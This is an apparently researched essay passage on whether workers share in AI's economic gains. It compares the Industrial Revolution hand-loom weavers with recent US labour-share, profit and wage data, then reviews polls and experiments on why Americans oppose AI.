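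The cost-of-living index already includes whatever workers gained from cheaper goods. Between 1770 and 1840, pay adjusted for the cost of living did not keep up with output per worker, as it would have if falling prices had passed on the full benefit of the machines. EPI likewise adjusts today's American pay for consumer prices, so its pay line already includes the savings from cheaper televisions, and adding them again to close the gap would count them twice. A defender of ITIF could answer that price indexes undervalue new products. This is plausible, since no index can easily measure what a telephone was worth to people who had never had one. Correcting for this would raise the growth of real pay by some unknown amount, but it would also raise the growth of real output, so it would not obviously close the gap.

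ITIF (2020) had accepted, citing Crafts, that wages grew more slowly than output per worker between 1770 and 1820, by 12% against 16%. Stopping in 1820 makes the gap look small. By 1830 the figures were 14% and 25%, and by 1840 they were 27% and 44%, though pay had nearly caught up by 1850. ITIF also cites the version of the same paper that Crafts published in 2022, to show that workers kept their share of income. But that version's abstract also states that output per worker grew faster than what wages would buy. ITIF can fairly use the paper against the claim that capitalists took the workers' share, but not to show that workers' living standards kept pace.

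### The hand-loom weavers

Averages show very little about people who lost their trade. Crafts, who thinks Engels' pause has been exaggerated, calls the effect of the machines on some workers "devastating". His main example is the hand-loom weavers, who earned about 6 shillings a week in 1770, 23 in 1805 and 6 again by 1830. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 by 1850.

Falling prices had helped the weavers at first. Factory spinning expanded in the 1780s and produced so much yarn that far more weavers were needed. Competition worked here as ITIF describes, with machines in one trade creating work in the next. But Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the weavers' high earnings then helped to end their prosperity. Owners could save more by replacing weavers when they were expensive, so even a fairly inefficient power loom was worth developing.

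A weaver whose pay fell from 23 shillings to 6 lost nearly three-quarters of his income. He could have kept his old standard of living only if the price of everything he bought had fallen by the same proportion. Prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, but by much less than that. Cheap cloth could make only a small difference. If a weaver's family spent a tenth of its money on cloth, even free cloth would save it only that tenth.

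New jobs might have made up for more of the loss. By Allen's count, the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. Those figures do not show whether weavers got any of the new jobs, and a man of fifty who had worked a loom since childhood was unlikely to be hired as a clerk.

The lower price of cloth also caused the harm to the weavers. They sold their work by the piece, and when power looms made cloth cheaper, merchants paid hand weavers less for each piece, so part of what buyers saved came out of the weavers' wages. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes weavers falling into poverty and unemployment as the price of cloth dropped.

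An output price index would not show this loss. If the price of cloth had also fallen by three-quarters, a weaver's weekly earnings would have bought as many yards in 1830 as in 1805, so his pay adjusted for the price of cloth would not have fallen.

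## Whether workers are sharing in the gains from AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have been in wide use only since late 2022, so there is much less evidence about who has gained from them than about the hand-loom weavers' pay, which historians can follow over decades. People who think workers are not sharing in the gains often point to the US labour share, which has fallen to its lowest level on record.

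*Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) put U.S. workers' share of national income at 54.1% in June 2026, down from 55.3% a year earlier. Revised data later lowered the June figure to 53.7%, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, was 0.7% higher than a year earlier, while output per hour was 2.4% higher.

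### What the labour share measures

The official figure covers businesses outside farming and leaves out government and nonprofit organisations:

labour share = (employees' compensation + estimated pay of the self-employed) ÷ output

BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour for their work as employees do, and it counts the rest of their income as capital income. For example, if a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours and makes $100,000 in a year when employees average $45 an hour, BLS counts $90,000 as pay and $10,000 as capital income. If she makes $150,000 the next year for the same hours, and employees still average $45, all of the extra $50,000 counts as capital income, even if she earned it by taking on harder jobs.

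This matters more than it used to. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a Tax Foundation analysis by DiSalvo and York, estimates that the method counted less than a fifth of self-employed people's income as capital income in 1990 and counts about half today.

Tax avoidance also distorts the figures for companies. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared), cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other owners who work in their own firms. Many changed their firms' legal form to cut their taxes, which reclassified some of their pay as profit. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the labour share's decline to such changes. Bernstein still thinks the decline matters, partly because it continued while unemployment was low, when workers can usually push for a bigger share.

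A broader measure takes employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is all the income the economy generates. It counts only what employees receive, so self-employed pay doesn't have to be estimated. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income.

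Owners don't receive the whole of the other half. DiSalvo and York divide up each dollar of income in the second quarter of 2026:

| Type of income | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Benefits | 8.9 |
| After-tax profits, interest and rents | Nearly 17 |
| Income of the self-employed and business partners | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | Nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports, including tariffs | 7.0 |
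| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

The 17 cents of profits, interest and rents include 3.6 cents that nobody receives in cash. Those 3.6 cents are an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

Employees received 68.3% of private income, excluding taxes and depreciation. That is close to the 69% they received in the late 1940s but below the 75% they reached in the 1970s. DiSalvo and York conclude that today's labour share is not unprecedented.

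The comparison with the 1940s is misleading, however, because far more people worked for themselves then, many of them on farms. The self-employed received about 18% of this income in the late 1940s and receive 9.1% today. DiSalvo and York think most self-employment income is pay for work. If all of it is, labour's share has fallen from about 87% to 77%, and the share going to profits, interest and rents has risen from 13% to 22.6%. If none of it is, labour's share has hardly changed. The first case is probably closer to the truth, which would mean that capital's share has risen, though by much less than the headlines suggest.

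### How much of the fall AI can explain

Most of the fall in the labour share came too early for AI to have caused it. By Scheid's figures, the official labour share averaged 61.7% in the 1990s and is now nine points lower. Only about 2.6 of those points have been lost since early 2025, so even if AI had caused that entire recent drop, it would account for less than a third of the fall. DiSalvo and York find that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

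The recent drop may also have other causes. Scheid reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the labour share has fallen since the pandemic much as it did after earlier recessions, and that it has fallen across all industries.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and tighter cost control, including slower hiring after firms took on too many people. "Productivity growth protects margins, not income," he wrote. Daco expects AI to concentrate gains in a small number of firms, as railways and the internet did at first, and he sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50%.

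The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, doubts that there has been a technology boom. Output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the faster growth mainly to employers who kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their headcount fall. If a firm has ten people doing eight people's work and two of them leave, its output per hour rises by 25% without any new technology.

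Philip Luck, who wrote the analysis, gives three main pieces of evidence. First, output has grown at about its old pace while hours worked have grown much more slowly. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up to about 5% a year. Second, a Federal Reserve measure of productivity that allows for how hard firms are working their staff and equipment grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Third, the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

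James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, tells Scheid that AI has let many firms delay or reduce hiring, which would also produce steady output with fewer hours. But the last result, which is the most important for judging AI, is evidence against AI being the main reason, because hours did not slow most in the industries that use it most.

But Luck's industry data end in 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. He also accepts that AI may have had effects inside individual firms too small to show up across an industry. In the third quarter of 2026, output and output per hour both grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours stayed flat, which looks more like the 1990s. One quarter is weak evidence, though, and output grew by only 2.6% over the full year. AI therefore probably explains little of the fall in the labour share up to 2024, and nobody yet knows how much it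 has contributed to the drop since then.

### The Apollo study of pay

If AI is holding down pay, the effect should appear first among people whose work it already does. Edlich and Slok (2026) looked for this effect in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using an index that Anthropic builds from records of how people use its AI model, Claude.

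Edlich and Slok call an occupation highly exposed if people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, with important tasks counting for more. Only 11 of the 321 occupations meet that definition, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. About 5.8 million people, or 3.7% of workers, work in the 11 occupations.

The study uses a method called *difference-in-differences*. It measures how much pay in the exposed occupations changed between 2015–22 and 2023–25, and subtracts the change in other occupations over the same years. In the form of an equation:

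log of real wage = the occupation's usual level + the effect of the year + β × (exposed occupation, 2023 or later)

The estimate of β is −0.067, which means that real wages in exposed occupations were about 6.5% lower than if they had kept pace with wages in other occupations. Someone who would otherwise have earned $50,000 lost about $3,200 a year. The equation measures the level of pay, so the estimate does not mean a new loss of this size every year, although Edlich and Slok describe it as wage growth 6.7 percentage points slower. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year.

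They found no clear effect on employment and suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by paying people less rather than by dismissing them. But their employment estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth.

The wage result depends heavily on where the line between exposed and unexposed occupations falls. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff from 50% of tasks to 40%, the effect shrank to 1.9%. When they raised it to 60%, the effect was 1.7% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their main figure is more than three times as large as either estimate, although they write that it sits between the two. With an effect of 1.9%, the same 5.8 million workers would lose about $8 billion a year instead of $28 billion.

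One possible explanation is that Edlich and Slok used each occupation's exact score for their main result instead of sorting occupations into two groups. The published tables include an estimate for blue-collar workers, which a comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs could not have produced because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If they did use exact scores, 6.7% is roughly the difference between an imaginary job in which people use Claude for every task and one in which they never use it. The 11 occupations score between 0.51 and 0.75, so their workers would have lost less than 6.7%.

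The wage data for individual occupations also point to a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, real wages fell by 6.1% for computer programmers but rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the exposed workers. Real wages rose in four of the 11 occupations, and those four employ more than three-fifths of the 5.8 million people. Across the 11, real wages fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with a rise of 0.4% across all 321 occupations, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. These figures do not include 2025.

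Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the labour market's recovery from the pandemic may have affected their results. Their index also covers only one company's AI. In an Apollo newsletter a few weeks earlier, Slok had warned that measures of exposure to AI differ most for the jobs people are most worried about. The study's main limitation is that it has no data on what firms produced or earned, so even if pay in these occupations did fall behind, it can't show that employers kept the difference.

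Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, reports that Anthropic's head of economics sees no damage to the labour market so far, and that a review of the research found little sign of wage decline across the economy. Both are compatible with a small loss of pay in a few occupations. The Apollo study is reasonable evidence of such a loss, but its 6.7% figure is probably too high.

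### ITIF's reply on profits

In August 2026, ITIF challenged the idea that shareholders are taking what workers lose. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, compares how fast different kinds of income grew between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2026:

| Type of income | Growth |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| After-tax corporate profits | 113% |
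| Profits that companies kept | 168% |
| Dividends and interest | 52% |
| Rental income | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |

None of these figures is adjusted for inflation, and total wages also grow when more people have jobs, so the 68% does not measure how much a typical worker's pay rose.

Long argues that shareholders have not done better than workers, because dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages. Companies kept most of the extra profit and could invest it in equipment and research.

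But retained profits still belong to shareholders. If a company spends $100 million of profit on a warehouse instead of paying a dividend, its shareholders can usually sell their shares for more. Employees share in that gain only if they own shares too. The retained profits in the national accounts also include money that companies use to buy back their own shares, which goes to shareholders in cash.

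Another reason the 52% is a poor measure of what shareholders received is that it combines dividends with interest. Companies deduct interest before they calculate their profit, so the combined figure does not show how much of that profit they paid out.

Long's figure for workers is also incomplete, because wages and salaries leave out benefits. Including benefits would neither fix the argument nor reverse it. They now make up less than a fifth of compensation, so even if employers had provided none in 2015, total compensation would have grown by only about 104%, still less than profits.

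Long's argument that some of labour's lost share went to homeowners and the government is stronger. The case for retained profits also has some historical support. In Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, owners' investment raised wages, but only after decades. People who make this argument today are asking workers to accept a smaller share now in return for a later gain that no one has promised.

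Neither side's figures reveal much about AI, since most of the period from 2015 to 2026 came before ChatGPT.

### Where AI's gains may have gone

No official statistic measures income from AI separately. The evidence is strongest for companies that sell AI equipment and weakest for companies that use AI.

*Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that after-tax profits reached 12.2% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024. The increase is worth about $3,300 a year for each American household. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, while the economy grew 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

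Demand for AI equipment probably explains part of the rise in computer profits, but profits can rise that much without AI. They rose by 590% in fossil fuels and 292% in chemicals, a category that consists largely of drugs. The industry figures also do not show how much AI developers have earned after paying for their computers.

Some of the money spent on AI goes abroad. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in summer 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023. Part of that pays foreign manufacturers and their workers, and part returns to American companies that design the chips. Some American construction workers also gain, because building data centres has kept them busy while high interest rates hold back housebuilding.

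To tell whether workers are sharing in the gains, researchers would need to know how much more firms produced because they used AI, and what happened to pay and prices at those firms. The Apollo study and the CSIS analysis do not measure this. According to BLS, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. But these figures include AI suppliers and companies that barely use AI, so they do not isolate the effects of using it.

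Some higher-paid staff may be gaining. Smith (2026) cites the accounting firm PwC's finding that employers pay 62% more for jobs that require AI skills. Those jobs may also require more experience or other scarce skills, so learning to use AI would not necessarily raise a worker's pay by 62%. Lichtenberg reports a survey in which workers who embraced AI earned $81,526 on average and those who resisted it $65,645, but managers and others who were already well paid were probably more likely to embrace it.

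Consumers have gained from AI services that cost them little or nothing. According to Fortune (2026), Slok argued in February 2026 that competition between AI developers had pushed prices for users towards zero, whereas early computer companies could charge high prices until rivals caught up. A worker who uses a free chatbot to understand a lease gains something that does not appear in any measure of pay. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total value of such help, and the people who benefit most may not be the ones whose jobs are at risk.

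AI may also have produced few gains to share so far. The same article cites a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise productivity by a total of 1.5% by 2035. If that is right, much of today's profit from AI comes from other companies' spending in the hope of future gains, and investors could lose money on that spending without workers gaining anything. Faster progress in AI would make the forecast too low.

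### Gains already taken and losses still to come

Workers can object that companies have shared too little of the money they have already made from AI, or that AI will later cause workers to lose their income. Both objections are about distribution if fair payment would end them, but supporting them requires different evidence.

There is good evidence that profits have grown faster than pay, but much less evidence that AI is the reason. A worker who resents the record profits of 2026 has a reasonable complaint about the economy as a whole, whether or not AI produced those profits.

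Workers' current pay can't show whether their complaints about the future are justified. Hand-loom weavers were highly paid in 1805 but had lost most of that pay by 1830. Real wages for customer service representatives rose by 2.6% while their numbers fell by 5.3%, and they could reasonably worry even if AI has not yet reduced their pay.

Lichtenberg suggests that lower pay may explain why workers resist AI. Workers themselves seem to worry more often about their future than about their current pay. In a June 2026 survey he cites, 45% said they were holding back because they feared becoming replaceable.

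Expected job losses can also hold down pay before they happen. An employee who thinks that software could soon do their job may be afraid to ask for a raise, which saves the employer money even if the software never works. No study has measured how often this happens.

The remedies differ too. A government could tax this year's profits and send every worker a cheque, which would address the complaint about gains already taken. But a customer service representative who expects to be out of work in three years would still worry about their income after that.

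## What opinion polls say about the reasons for opposing AI

Pay and profit figures can show whether workers have grounds to complain about who gains from AI, but not whether people oppose AI for that reason. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they dislike AI, but have asked for their reasons far less often.

### How wording changes the answer

On the research site Our World in Data, Roser compared five American surveys from 2026. In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, but the negative share ranged from 39% to 57%:

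| Pollster and subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% | 85% |
| Gallup: more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% | 81% |
| Annenberg: effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | – | 62% |
| Ipsos: bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | – | 58% |

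When a poll offers a middle answer, the people who choose it seem to be mainly those who would otherwise have been positive. Ipsos offered no middle answer and found 42% positive, compared with 9% in Pew's poll, which offered one. The negative shares were similar. Many people who call AI good when they have to choose probably have mixed feelings, while critics seem firmer in their views. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about people's feelings and Ipsos asked about society.

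A negative answer in a poll also doesn't necessarily mean that someone opposes AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Half of those surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, yet 73% were willing to let it help them at least a little with daily tasks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it.

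Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% agreed. Several of the polls that come closest to asking about fairness used online opt-in panels, so their exact percentages are less reliable than Pew's or Gallup's.

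Even a "not sure" option can move the result by several points. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist in early May, it offered three answers about the pace of AI and no way to say they were unsure, and 71% chose "too fast". Three weeks later YouGov asked a similar question and 65% said "too quickly" (*Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*). About 12% gave no opinion that time, which could account for the whole drop.

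Answers to questions about work vary the most, depending on whose job the question concerns. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pair of surveys by a University of Pennsylvania research centre, 29% of adults were worried in early spring about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Another 30% were not working. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a June poll with Ipsos, found that 53% feared job loss in their household. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country within 20 years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 79% expected this within ten years.

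### Who people expect to gain

The most direct question about who gains from AI comes from Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). Groundwork, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate profiteering, surveyed 1,533 members of the American workforce with Ipsos in June. It found that 51% thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefit would go to workers. One in seven thought nobody would benefit. Groundwork has an interest in finding that workers feel shut out, but a slightly slanted question could not explain a gap this wide between owners and workers.

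Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports on an index that the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience launched in October, using online answers from more than 7,300 adults. The index subtracts negative answers from positive ones, giving +10 for the statement that AI will speed up economic growth and −30.4 for the statement that it will create more jobs. Growth was the only one of the six subjects with a positive score. Berkowitz describes this as a gap between what AI will do for people collectively and what it will do for them individually. But both statements are about the country as a whole, so someone with a secure job could agree that AI will bring growth without more jobs and still expect to benefit from it.

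Americans may not be very confident about growth either. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect on "the economy", 19% expected it to be positive and 38% negative. But perhaps many people expect output to rise and still don't think that will be good for the economy.

In its May poll for The Economist, YouGov asked how likely it was "that AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone". YouGov's *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought this unlikely and only 8% very likely. Among those who thought it unlikely, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 51% of all respondents. The question combines two predictions, that AI will create gains and that everyone will benefit from them, so people who answered "unlikely" were not necessarily worried about distribution. Some may expect the rich to keep the gains, while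 others may think AI is a bubble that will produce none.

Political views affect how people describe the problem. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 54% of a random sample saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. The share was 66% among Democrats but only 36% among Republicans, and it hardly varied with income. Majorities in both parties worried about job losses. Many Republicans therefore seem to expect AI to eliminate jobs but not to see this as a problem of inequality, and a pollster who asked only about "inequality" would miss their concern.

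Republicans were more receptive to a question about sharing the money. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies treat workers and the public, reports in its poll *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* that 62% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest adults preferred options such as public ownership stakes and retraining. People who like AI may also want a share of the money, so the poll is evidence of what the public thinks is fair rather than of why people oppose AI.

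### Danger, principle, control and performance

Many people fear dangerous AI, but how many depends on how strong a fear the pollster asks about. In the September poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. A month later, 33% told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction. Both results can be accurate, since a person can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill comments that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Sharing AI's gains more fairly would not remove that worry either.

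Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Other popular answers are harder to classify. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the October poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control. According to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 27% said the pace was about right. A programmer who wants time to retrain and a protester who fears superintelligence could both say "too fast". "Human control" could also mean either preventing an AI system from escaping its operators or giving ordinary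 people a say in how companies use it.

Kennedy and colleagues asked more clearly about personal control and found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% a year earlier. Only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), a survey of 1,741 voters by the polling firm Change Research, gives examples of this grievance. Several people resented search engines that show AI answers automatically. One man wrote, "It's forced upon me," a complaint that payment from Google might well not resolve.

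Objections of principle seem strong but limited to certain uses. In the same Pew survey, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Yet 74% accepted at least a small role for AI in weather forecasting, and 66% did in developing medicines. Pew did not ask people to assume that the AI would work well, so some of those who opposed using it to judge couples may have done so because they expected it to judge poorly.

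Doubts about AI's performance are also widespread, but they are fading. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. More Americans still answered "worse" than "better" in 2026, but the share answering "worse" had fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Over the same period, the share who thought AI does more harm than good went from 40% to 39%. If poor performance were the main reason for disliking AI, that share should have fallen further.

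The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey nearly 52,000 people in late 2025. Respondents were more willing to have AI involved in work tasks they thought it did well, which is consistent with opposing AI because they doubt its performance. But 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research, and nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth thought AI did research at least as well as people and still did not want it involved, though some of them may do no research at work.

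Few Americans trust the organisations that would have to address these objections. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and that about six in ten are not confident that companies will develop and use it responsibly. Gallup found that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result. This distrust could make people doubt a promise of shared profits as easily as a promise of safety, so it does not show which they care about more.

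### Income, age and use of AI

If opposition to AI is mainly about money, the people with the most to lose should be the most worried. Poll results by income partly support this. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. In Groundwork's survey, 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 thought AI would replace their jobs, compared with 5% of high earners.

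The results for education are less consistent. Groundwork found that 46% of workers with a college degree expected AI to improve their own jobs, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. In Anthropic's survey, however, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with no more than a high school education. Anthropic asked about job loss as a harm from AI in general, while Groundwork asked about respondents' own work. Highly educated people may expect other people to lose their jobs, or they may expect AI to improve their own jobs for a while and then replace them.

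Young people dislike AI more than older people do, although they use it more. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Worry about jobs can't by itself explain why young people are more negative about AI. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, but they were also the most likely age group to think that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone (45%, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over). In Annenberg's surveys, the age gap was wider for the environment than for jobs. Among adults under 30, 67% expected AI to have a negative effect on the environment and 69% expected a negative effect on jobs, compared with 35% and 50% of those 65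 and over.

People who use AI often have a better opinion of it overall, but not of what it will do to employment. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years and sorted the answers by how often people had used it in the past month:

| Expect a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
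| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Either way, the figures for jobs suggest that AI companies can't expect this worry to disappear as more people try their products. Anthropic's results are more encouraging for the companies, since 54% of people who use AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use it at work. But Anthropic asked whether people were worried, while Annenberg asked what they expected, and people can expect job losses without worrying about them. Annenberg's figures also give little reason to think that heavy users feel safe themselves. In early spring, 31% of them were worried about losing their own jobs or hours, compared with 26% of non-users, who were less likely to be working.

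### Reasons in people's own words

A pollster can avoid suggesting answers by letting people write their own. Pew did this in June 2025 with the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high, asking for their main reason. Pew's staff then sorted the answers into categories, and some answers went into more than one. Kennedy and colleagues report the leading themes:

| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of this group |
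|---|---|
| AI weakens human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes accurate information harder to find or recognise | 18% |
| People may be unable to control it | 17% |
| Criminals and others may misuse it | 11% |

Neither jobs nor inequality appears among these themes. A teacher who took part worried that children would not develop curiosity or learn to solve problems, and dividing AI's profits more fairly would not address that worry. These answers are the best polling evidence that much of the unease is not about who gains. But they predate the layoffs and faster progress of 2026, and the wording "risks for society" may have led people to think more about culture than about their wages.

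In February 2026, Change Research asked voters a different open question, how they expected AI to change things over the next five years, and got a different leading answer. About one in five of those who answered mentioned AI replacing workers, automating jobs or concentrating wealth. Misinformation came second and the loss of human skills third. Change Research counted fear of job loss and resentment of the owners' wealth together, so the poll doesn't show how common each objection was.

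The two surveys differ in date, wording and respondents. No single reason dominates in either. The most common answer in each came from little more than a quarter of those who gave reasons.

### Why the polls do not give a percentage

People who choose from a list name far more worries than people who write their own answers. When Anthropic showed respondents 20 possible harms, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming dependent on AI for thinking and 52% about misinformation. Some respondents may never have considered a harm before they saw it on the list.

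The list of answers a poll offers can also determine which worry comes first. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. Electricity is not among the leading themes in Pew's open-ended answers. The poll RealClearPolling describes also asked about data centres, which may have made people think of power bills.

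Most people also hold several objections at once. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% of greater inequality and 33% of extinction. These figures add up to 287%, so the average respondent saw a high risk of almost three of the five outcomes. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job loss, because he could imagine self-driving trucks on his local interstate. He also brought up the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

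*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, measured how closely such worries go together. In October 2025, 403 people rated their concern about 16 issues, including inequality, job loss, scams and superintelligence. People who worried more about any one issue tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. These results may exaggerate the connection, because some people choose high numbers whatever the question. But they suggest that people often distrust AI in general first and then agree with many specific reasons for distrusting it.

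Expecting an unfair outcome is also different from opposing AI because of it. YouGov's fairness question shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Since 64% of Americans doubted that everyone would gain, and 69% of those doubters were pessimistic about AI, the proportion of Americans who were both is:

0.64 × 0.69 ≈ 44%

That is 44 of the 51 percentage points of pessimists, or about 86% of them. The poll is consistent with any share of the pessimism being due to unfair sharing, from zero, if all these people would have been just as pessimistic about an AI boom that enriched everybody, to 86%, if unfair sharing was the reason in every case. About 20% of Americans doubted that everyone would gain but were not pessimistic.

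To narrow the range, a pollster would have to ask the pessimists whether they would change their minds if everyone shared in the gains. People don't always predict this accurately, so some researchers instead describe different outcomes to randomly chosen groups and compare their reactions.

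## Experiments that change what AI can do or who benefits

An experiment can separate motives that a poll leaves mixed together, because the researcher decides what people are reacting to. Suppose 2,000 people read about a company that replaces staff with AI, and each is randomly told either that shareholders keep the savings or that the displaced staff receive them. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second oppose the change, the 15-point difference comes from who gains, because random assignment has made the groups alike in other respects. The researcher could also randomly vary how capable the AI is said to be. Researchers have varied both who gains and what the AI can do, but usually one at a time.

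### Better and cheaper AI

In October 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published *Performance or Principle*, which tests whether people would accept AI if it worked better. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 Americans each rated about ten of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was at the time and again with an imagined AI that outperforms people at a lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

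Friis and Riley also measured objections of principle, which they call "moral repugnance", on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, compared with 2.17 for file clerks. About 12% of occupations stayed off limits even when the AI was better and cheaper.

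These figures divide the occupations roughly as follows, if none lost support when the AI improved:

| Public view of automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Supported with current AI | 30% |
| Supported only with better and cheaper AI | 28% |
| Still not supported, but not off limits | 30% |
| Off limits on moral grounds | 12% |

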